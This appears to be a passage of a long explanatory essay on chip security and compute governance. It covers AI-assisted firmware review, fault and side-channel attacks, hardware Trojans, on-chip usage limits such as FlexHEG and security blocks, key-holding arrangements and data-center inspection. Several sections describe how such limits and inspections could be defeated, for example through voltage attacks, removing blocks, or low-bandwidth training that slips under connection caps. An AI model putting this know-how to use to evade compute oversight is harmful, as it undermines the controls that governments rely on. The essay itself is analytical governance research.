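The first step matters because correct security code can look wrong. OpenTitan's boot firmware represents "true" and "false" by the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so an attacker who flips a single bit with a laser or a voltage pulse cannot turn one into the other. A reviewer who doesn't know this might report these numbers as a mistake, or overlook a place where they are missing.

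Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings in Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT, as previously unknown security flaws. The total includes repeats, since 37 of the findings come from several scans of the same Caliptra code. It also includes missing protections that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access. Where more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance, mainly because one maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own. Because they disagreed largely about what counts as a flaw, the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the code was.

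Mjolnir works from source code, a description of the threats and an AI model, without access to a chip's secrets. The model can be a commercial one or an open-weight one that runs on the user's own computers. An average scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost between $8 and $180, depending on which of three commercial models MacDonald and colleagues used. Defenders have used Mjolnir to check more than 800 proposed code changes in three projects, many presumably before the code reached a product. But the tool is public, so an attacker can run it on the same files. In five scans with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan, so an attacker who pays for a few more scans than the defenders may well find something they missed.

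A closed company can run the same tool on its own code and keep both the code and the findings private. AI review therefore weakens one argument for openness, that only a large community can find the flaws. It also makes a leak of closed source code more dangerous, because a thief no longer needs a team of specialists to read it.

Public repairs can help attackers too. To test Mjolnir on known flaws, MacDonald and colleagues identified 34 security fixes among 295 public changes to Caliptra's firmware. Mjolnir found 10 of these problems with one model and 17 with a stronger one. Only five of the 34 fixes had an official vulnerability number. An attacker could read the same changes and look for products that still run the old code. The owner can update most firmware, but the boot code and the circuit are permanent after manufacturing. Publication is therefore safest when reviewers have enough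 time before the chip is made, because a flaw in those parts that they find later may help attackers for as long as the chip is in use.

### Physical attacks and contests

An attacker who has the chip can attack it even if the code has no mistakes. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who records it thousands of times may be able to work out the secret key. This is a side-channel attack. In a fault attack, the attacker uses a laser or an electrical pulse to make the chip skip an instruction or misread a value.

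Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, used both methods on OpenTitan's engineering samples and production chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes laser equipment, power measurements and an assumed attacker with "very strong" capabilities. The work led to several hardening measures, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. But the institute's accounts include no list of flaws and don't state how long each attack took, so an outsider cannot tell how well the chip resisted the attacks. The institute also worked with Google and lowRISC, and the high certification it mentions is the laboratory's, not the chip's. The most useful result for others may be the public catalog of tests, which another laboratory could use to repeat the measurements.

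Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that computes signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, is better evidence that publication attracts outside reviewers. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) lists outside analyses of Adams Bridge's first release. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh of Florida Atlantic University reported a power analysis attack on the signature circuit. Saarinen read the published source code and found that the designers had only partly applied masking, which splits a secret into random pieces so that power consumption does not reveal it. They had not split the key. He could see this without a finished chip, which a closed design would not have allowed.

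An attacker could have read the same file, but the timing helped the defenders because Saarinen could analyze the design before anyone had made a chip from it.

Contests such as Hack@DAC, in which organizers plant flaws in a chip design for contestants to find, provide weaker evidence. MacDonald and colleagues mention one that used a deliberately flawed design based on OpenTitan. The number of flaws contestants find depends on how many the organizers planted and how well they hid them, so it does not indicate how many flaws the real OpenTitan has. MacDonald and colleagues also cite research in which language models solved such tasks by comparing similar pieces of code, without reasoning about security, but a real flaw in a new design has no clean version to compare it with.

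### GhostWrite and the comparison of chips

In 2024 researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany found a severe flaw in the XuanTie C910, a RISC-V processor core from the Chinese designer T-Head. They called it GhostWrite. Operating systems normally stop one program from touching another's memory. On the C910, any program could read and change the whole memory of the machine, as described in CISPA's *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*. The researchers found it with a method called differential fuzzing:

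1. A computer generates sequences of instructions, many of them unusual.
2. The researchers run each sequence on RISC-V processors of several designs.
3. Software compares the results.
4. If one processor differs from the others, someone investigates whether it violates the standard.

The method benefits from an open standard because many companies build their own circuits for the same instructions and are unlikely to make identical mistakes. The researchers needed only finished chips, not published source code, and could have tested a proprietary RISC-V core in the same way. GhostWrite is evidence that open standards help people find flaws, but it also shows that a company can implement an open standard badly.

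The fault is in the circuitry of the vector extension, the part of the processor that applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so the only known remedy is to turn that part off. The researchers told Hackster, in *GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores*, that this disables "around half of the CPU's functionality". Recent versions of Linux do this automatically. The flaw also affects the related C920 core, which Sophgo used in its SG2042 server processor.

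Closed designs have also had serious flaws. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported several in confidential-computing hardware, including AMD's, the subject of *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Secrecy evidently did not stop skilled researchers from finding these flaws, though it may have delayed them or deterred less skilled ones.

The tests of OpenTitan, Caliptra and the C910 do not establish whether open or closed chips are more secure, because none included a comparable closed chip. Counts of known flaws are also unreliable evidence, because open projects announce problems that closed companies can repair without telling anyone, and popular products attract more researchers than obscure ones. A fair test would need an open chip and a closed chip with the same function, made on similar processes by teams of similar skill. Independent testers would attack both with the same budget,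 using source code for only the open one, and record the flaws and how long each took to find. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test.

### Why source code does not prove what is in the chip

Even perfect source code would not prove that a particular chip is safe. A careful user can compile the published code of ordinary software and check that the result is identical to the program on the computer. Users cannot check a chip this way, and someone could alter the design in the layout, in the masks that the foundry makes from it, or in the factory.

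Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan. The foundry itself could make the change, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee with access to the files, or someone who intercepts them on their way to the factory, could also do it. Attestation would not necessarily reveal the change, because a Trojan can leave the firmware untouched.

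To check the chip, an outsider would have to photograph its interior and compare the image with the layout. Even when a design is open, its layout is often confidential because it contains the foundry's standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. Publishing the source code therefore does not by itself allow the public to make this comparison.

### Photographing chips at four process sizes

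In a study presented at a security conference in 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested whether comparing chips with their layouts can reveal differences. They used four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. One team made small changes to the layouts so that they no longer fully matched the finished chips. A second team ground the chips down, photographed them from the back with a scanning electron microscope and used software to look for the differences. The second team reportedly found 37 of the 40 changes. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the images and confirmed that all three misses and most of the false alarms were on the 28-nanometer chip.

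The misses could have had either of two causes. If the photographs were too blurred, a better microscope would help. But if different cells really look alike, it might not. To separate the two, Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 photographs of each type of cell and recorded the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Then they compared cells of equal width that do different things:

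similarity = matching vias ÷ total number of vias, with each matching pair counted once

If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75. A similarity of 1 means the method cannot distinguish the two cells. Five pairs in the 28-nanometer library had a similarity of 1, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometers and none at 65. Most of these pairs at 28 nanometers have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes on the signal it receives, and an inverter, which reverses it.

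The new method would have caught every change that Puschner's team planted in 2023, so better software can make up for some of the poor images. But that team had not deliberately chosen look-alike cells, as a knowledgeable attacker would. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated the danger on Ibex, an open RISC-V core that OpenTitan also uses. They replaced just two cells in a 28-nanometer layout with their opposites. The processor then treated every program as having the highest privileges, so any program could read the keys in protected memory. They simulated these changes without manufacturing the chip.

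A tester could easily expose this Trojan in another way, by running a program that tries to read forbidden memory. A version activated only by a secret signal would pass that test, but it would need many more altered cells. Published source code could help an attacker find the few gates worth altering, though an attacker with the layout could find them without it. As a simple countermeasure, designers can set their tools to avoid the look-alike cells.

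The method is not ready for current accelerators, for several reasons:

- It destroys the chip. An inspector can examine a sample from a shipment, but not the accelerators that will actually run.
- Leading accelerators use far smaller features than 28 nanometers and contain tens of billions of transistors, so an inspector would have to take and align many more photographs.
- It cannot detect changes in doping, the chemical treatment that gives a transistor its electrical properties. A foundry could alter a circuit in this way without moving anything visible.
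- The inspector needs a genuine layout. Puschner and colleagues could be sure of theirs, whereas a government inspecting an NVIDIA GPU would have to get it from NVIDIA.

### Huang's infrared inspection

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, has tried to avoid the first of these problems. Buyers normally know a chip only by the label on its package, which Huang does not trust. He once opened several memory cards labelled as the same Kingston product and found a variety of chips inside. He also considers sending a chip to a laboratory insufficient, because someone could swap it on the way back. He wants owners to be able to check the chip they will use after it is installed in the device.

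Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a cheap way to inspect the inside of a chip. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometers, and an ordinary digital camera's sensor can still detect a little of that light. Huang removed the camera's infrared filter and lit the back of a chip with 1,070-nanometer lamps. The light passed through the silicon, reflected off the lowest metal layer and returned to the camera. He estimates that the signal is about 100 times weaker than in normal photography, so an exposure takes several seconds. The chip stays on its circuit board and still works afterwards.

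The images show features down to about one micrometer. Huang could count memory blocks and see the texture of the logic around them, but not individual logic gates, which are only about 0.8 micrometers tall on a 28-nanometer process. He could not have seen the two swapped cells in the Ibex core or a change in doping.

Huang therefore proposes to combine the images with a self-test, in which the chip mixes values from its normal operation into a checksum. To go undetected, a Trojan would have to fake the correct checksum, which takes extra circuits. The more values the designer includes, the more circuits the Trojan needs, until they are large enough to show up in the images. By Huang's rough calculation, a few bits would be enough at 28 nanometers, and smaller processes would need more. His images show that the camera works, but he has not built a chip to test the combination.

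Huang argues that the method works best with open designs, because the owner can learn from the source code which features to look for. With a closed chip, people would first have to collect photographs of many samples and agree on what a normal one looks like. Comparing chips with that norm could expose a counterfeit or an unannounced change between batches, but not a Trojan present in every sample.

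Data center GPUs would be harder to photograph than the small chips he used. Someone would first have to remove the cooler, and in a chip with stacked dies, the upper die would probably hide much of the lower one. His purpose also differs from a regulator's. He writes for owners who want to hold their own keys and trust nobody else, least of all the maker, and he admits that few people share this position. In compute governance, the owner may be the one trying to deceive the inspector, and could show a clean chip to the camera while using another.

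## What design studies propose for limits built into chips

An overseer may discover an accelerator in the wrong country, or a training run larger than its owner declared, and still have no way to stop it. Some engineers therefore propose building limits into the chip. In the simplest version, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls offline licensing, a license unlocks a set number of operations. After performing them, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets another license. A smuggled accelerator would work only until its license ran out.

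In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) argued that makers could add such a limit to some existing chips within a year by changing the firmware. According to public documentation, the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. There is also a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock features of processors they already own. But a limit in firmware depends on a single signature check when the chip starts, and an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at that moment may get it to accept altered firmware. Later designs try to make the limit harder to remove.

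### Three designs

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data to the left or right. It works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes on to whoever issues licenses.
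3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a license for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the logic stops and the chip's results become useless.

The random number stops owners from reusing old licenses. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day, the issuer would sign about 3.7 × 10¹³ licenses in five years. The chance that a new random number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The design doesn't require anyone to send the chip an "off" signal, which would not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

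The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures accounts for most of each block and needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. For the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The blocks would use 0.5% of the chip's transistors, which equals their share of the area only if they are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against power analysis and voltage attacks. Even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the transistors. The engineering is a bigger obstacle, because the blocks complicate the chip's layout and a flaw in them could stop a chip that has a valid license.

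An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them, and then do the same on every other chip. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, some without any cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) instead propose a single supervising chip, a "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read data and instructions passing in either direction. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the design, called FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone breaks into it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and, optionally, blows fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

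Because the guarantee processor is programmable, its rules can be more specific than a license. It could allow every job except training runs above a certain size, or keep a model encrypted so that only other approved devices can run it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 compute units, which requires about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They also consider replacing an existing server's network card, which carries data to other machines, with a guarantee processor. The enclosure may be harder to build. IBM and another company sell small cryptographic devices in enclosures with the highest US security rating, but an accelerator gives off far more heat than those devices.

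The third design uses counters that the accelerator already has. Ansari, citing a RAND study, reports that the H100 counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Extra logic could compare these counts with a maximum set by a license. This design is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to defeat, because engineers included the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and an enclosed processor for international agreements.

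A rule about model size requires adding up operation counts from thousands of chips, because a single H100 at 40% utilization would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Security blocks and counters can limit how much someone uses a chip, but they do not record which model the work was for. FlexHEG devices are supposed to exchange signed records and add them up without counting any work twice.

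### How far the designs have got

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms for overseeing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones include cloud records, physical inspection and export controls. On-chip metering, off-switches and FlexHEG need research and development, and a requirement that several parties jointly approve a training run is speculative. The least developed mechanisms are mostly those that a treaty between rivals would need. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private.

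Two estimates suggest that a limit would take roughly 4 to 8 years to matter. Ansari cites one of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip companies to develop the new chips and another 4 years for the chips to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add FlexHEG to all leading accelerators and 2.7 to 3.9 years for these to displace older chips, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. Even if a leading chipmaker had started in April 2026, the first estimate implies that the new chips would not finish spreading until between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip manufacturing would let governments impose such a limit, but it erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

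Published prototypes cover only parts of these designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using security functions in existing processors to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. These records can support a claim about past work, but they do not stop the developer from running other software. Ansari wrote that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the embedded blocks or FlexHEG, or tested either against physical attacks.

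The most detailed recent test of a limit, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), simulated an NVIDIA A100 running language models with parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting the capacity of one shared cache to an eighth slowed the processing of a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the generation of the answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed generation instead. Such restrictions could therefore slow particular kinds of work without shutting the chip down. They need fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage elements, a negligible number on a GPU, and settle within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The simulations did not include training, and the design assumes that nobody can alter the circuits.

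### Open design and open control

Openness affects these limits in two ways that people easily confuse. It may let people read the chip's design, and it may let them change what runs on the finished chip.

| | Owner can install any firmware | Chip accepts only firmware signed by fixed key holders |
|---|---|---|
| **Published design** | Owner can read the limit and delete it | Anyone can inspect the limit, but the owner cannot delete it |
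| **Secret design** | Owner can replace the firmware, though writing a replacement is hard | Owner can neither inspect the limit nor delete it |

If the source code is public, an engineer can always compile a version without the limit, but a chip in the right-hand column of the table will not start it. A chip in the left-hand column would start it, and an attestation would reveal the change only after the limit was gone. NVIDIA's GPUs now belong in the bottom right, and FlexHEG would belong in the top right.

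In Petrie's main design, even an attacker who photographed the whole chip could not forge a license, because the blocks contain only public keys.

A company could still take the published source code, remove the blocks or substitute its own public key, and send the altered design to a foundry. The fixed keys would not protect against this, so the overseer would again depend on the foundry. The existing US foundry rule is based on transistor counts and doesn't include a check for usage limits, so a government that wanted that check would have to add it.

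Some open-source developers object in principle to hardware that rejects modified code. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used software license, requires makers of consumer products that contain software under the license to let owners install modified versions. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open security designs that FlexHEG might use, have a more permissive license that doesn't require this. A chip can therefore contain open-source code and still enforce a limit against its owner's wishes.

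### Who holds the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the license-signing key as the real governing authority. The holder has more power if the rules can change. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ban on training above a certain number of operations, enforced partly by caps built into chips. They expect experts to revise the threshold as algorithms improve, so someone would need the power to change the cap on chips that companies have already bought.

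The chip's maker is the simplest choice to issue licenses, since NVIDIA already signs its own firmware. But customers would have to trust one company, and the US government could order it to withhold licenses. A national regulator has clearer legal authority at home, but foreign buyers would need another country's permission to run their own data centers.

Several parties could also hold the power jointly, with *k* of *n* holders required to sign each decision. Raising *k* makes the power harder to abuse but also makes decisions easier to obstruct, because any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block one by refusing to sign. With five states and a requirement of four signatures, four states could impose a rule on the fifth, and any two could block a change. If only three signatures were required, it would take three states to block a change, but three could also impose one on the other two.

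Obstruction is especially dangerous when licenses expire, because a state that refuses to sign could shut down everyone's chips. To limit this risk, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that makers install the approving states' public keys during assembly and that each set of rules last perhaps three months. If the states could not all agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. A single state could then block a change but could not stop the chips. A majority could still shut them down by refusing to extend the rules, so smaller states would have to trust that no such majority would form.

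The holders must also protect their keys, because a thief could issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends backups in several places, hardware that never releases the key, and different keys for different batches of chips. Licenses that last for days would give operators time to restore a broken connection.

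### How rivals could trust the same chip

FlexHEG's designers want its components to be open source because no country would accept supervisory hardware that might contain a rival's back door. NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the design of a whole GPU for this purpose. But the guarantee processor is small and does little of the accelerator's work, so its maker could publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne place the processor on the path that data must take into and out of the accelerator, so relying on its measurements does not require trusting the accelerator's internal design.

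Petrie and colleagues outline how two rival states could come to trust such a device:

1. The maker gives both sides the source code and design documents, and their experts question any choice that looks suspicious.
2. Both sides monitor the factory that makes the guarantee processors and enclosures.
3. Inspectors pick finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the design.
4. An international body registers all powerful AI chips, so that neither side can build a secret data center with chips that lack the device.

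Petrie and Aarne add safeguards for the processor. States could order three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. States could also use a reprogrammable chip, whose regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot and whose circuits can be rearranged to disrupt a hidden Trojan.

The third step depends on chip imaging, which does not yet work reliably for the smallest features. A guarantee processor does not need to be as fast as an accelerator, so its maker could use an older manufacturing process, which produces larger features that are easier to image. However, a slower processor could recheck less of the accelerator's work.

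The enclosure is harder to reconcile with openness. Makers of secure enclosures publish little about how they detect intruders. Petrie and Aarne suspect that the makers rely partly on secrecy because attackers have the advantage in physical security. Two governments that inspected the sensors closely enough to trust them would also learn how to attack them. FlexHEG therefore needs an enclosure that still works when a hostile state knows the design, and neither existing product is publicly known to do so.

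### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed to comply with US export limits. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also said US experts had claimed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit documents. Earlier that month, NVIDIA had announced that it would resume H20 sales to China.

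A social media account with reported links to China's state broadcaster then alleged that hardware back doors could shut the H20 down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any back doors, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches in principle. He argued that they would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit, and distinguished them from optional software that users control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, as a warning.

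The dispute shows how hard it is for the maker of a closed chip to disprove a claim that the chip has a back door. NVIDIA could submit documents, but outsiders could not check them against the complete source code of the H20's firmware and circuits. The regulator's statement included no technical proof of a back door, and the dispute itself is not evidence of one.

A published design would have let Chinese engineers look for a hidden shutdown function. Finding one that openly used an American key would have confirmed their fear. Publishing a design helps buyers find functions they do not know about, but they also need a say in who controls a known off-switch.

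Even that might not have settled the matter, because China had other reasons to discourage purchases. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government restricted imports of the more powerful H200 to special cases such as university research. Different observers attributed this to security concerns, support for Chinese chipmakers and trade negotiations with the United States, and no technical design can address the last two.

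### Attacks, concentrated power and chips without limits

Reber's objection that a kill switch creates a weakness applies to open designs too. A limit adds circuits that may have flaws, a key that attackers may try to steal and a connection for licenses. Petrie acknowledges that operators of an isolated data center might worry that the channel used to send out the blocks' random numbers could carry other data. Shared keys and longer licenses reduce these dangers but do not remove them. A hospital or bank with no plans to train large models would take on the burden and risk of the limit without benefiting from it. Governments could reduce the burden by requiring limits only on chips for large clusters.

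Whether attackers could defeat a limit depends on who they are, and Ansari distinguishes three groups. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for software flaws, which engineers can largely prevent with existing methods. Better-funded groups could try voltage attacks and power analysis on selected chips. A state could edit individual circuits with an ion beam, but doing so on thousands of chips would be impractical. It would be more likely to succeed by inserting a back door into the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip at once. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough for a treaty if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear monitoring.

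Many governments worry more about concentrated power than about hackers. A few states and companies could switch off a large part of the world's computing, and an oppressive government could use the mechanism against its opponents. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose that several major states approve all rules, or that the devices only verify claims, without enforcing anything. Verification alone would give states no new means of coercion at first. But FlexHEG is programmable, so an update could later add enforcement, unless the makers fixed the limit to verification in hardware or every country could veto such updates.

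Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the case for giving anyone this power assumes advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. A reader who rejects that comparison has little reason to accept the drawbacks. They also acknowledge that a device cannot detect a user's intentions, since searching for flaws in a computer system involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

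Chipmakers that do not take part are the hardest problem. Owners can keep using older accelerators that lack built-in limits. Any state that can make chips can leave an agreement by producing new ones without the limits, and Huawei has no reason to install American keys. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which favors safeguards in hardware over restrictions on published AI models, argues that restricting access without offering an alternative drives users to smugglers and offshore providers. Limits on American chips could have the same effect if unrestricted Chinese chips were good enough.

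Petrie and colleagues reply that states might stay in an agreement because they fear an unrestrained race. In their simple model, an agreement is stable if early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. The figures roughly fit a short calculation. If the balance of power counts as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe count as 0, a defector can expect:

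0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At these values, leaving is worth about as much as staying. If the risk of catastrophe were 30%, the result would be 0.79 and staying would be clearly better. If a government expected victory to be worth three times the present balance, even a 30% risk would not deter it. These numbers represent beliefs that nobody can measure, so the model clarifies the conditions for an agreement but does not predict that one would last.

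### Checks that need nothing from the chip

Governments that could not agree on a device for every chip could still inspect data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors could count the accelerators in a data center, install cameras and return to check that none had been removed. These methods work equally well for NVIDIA's chips, Huawei's chips and chips built from published source code. Ansari rates inspection as deployable today but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous.

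Inspectors who know the number of chips can also ask how the operator used them. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations and that a data center has 10,000 H100s:

10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours

10²⁵ operations ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

The second line assumes 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, because inspectors cannot assume that a cheater would use the chips inefficiently. The operator would have to document at least 18.8 million chip-hours, or 87% of the total, to show that the data center could not have completed a forbidden run in those 90 days. Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs. This would require a data center that both countries trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. Inspectors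 would also have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites, since several data centers can train one model together.

Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 accelerators with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions because text needs little bandwidth. Even 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, take only about 3 megabits per second. Training one model across many groups normally requires far more traffic between them.

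But newer training methods need less bandwidth. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the participating sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange would come to 20 gigabytes, which averages about 70 megabits per second over the 38 minutes. To prevent such training, inspectors would have to set the limit below the speed of many home internet connections. A developer could get around a slightly higher limit by compressing the data or exchanging it less often.

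Electricity meters and infrared images can help find a data center that a government has not declared. They are less useful for determining what its chips are doing, and Ansari found no published study of how often attempts to detect training from power use raise false alarms. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, who can report a secret project whatever hardware it uses.

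All these checks need cooperation from the government that controls the site, or from people who work there. Inspectors can check a state that admits them without changing its chips. A state that keeps inspectors out is also unlikely to allow a rival's keys in its accelerators. Chip-based limits would be most useful when a state is willing to prove that it obeys a rule but does not want foreign inspectors to see its models or data.
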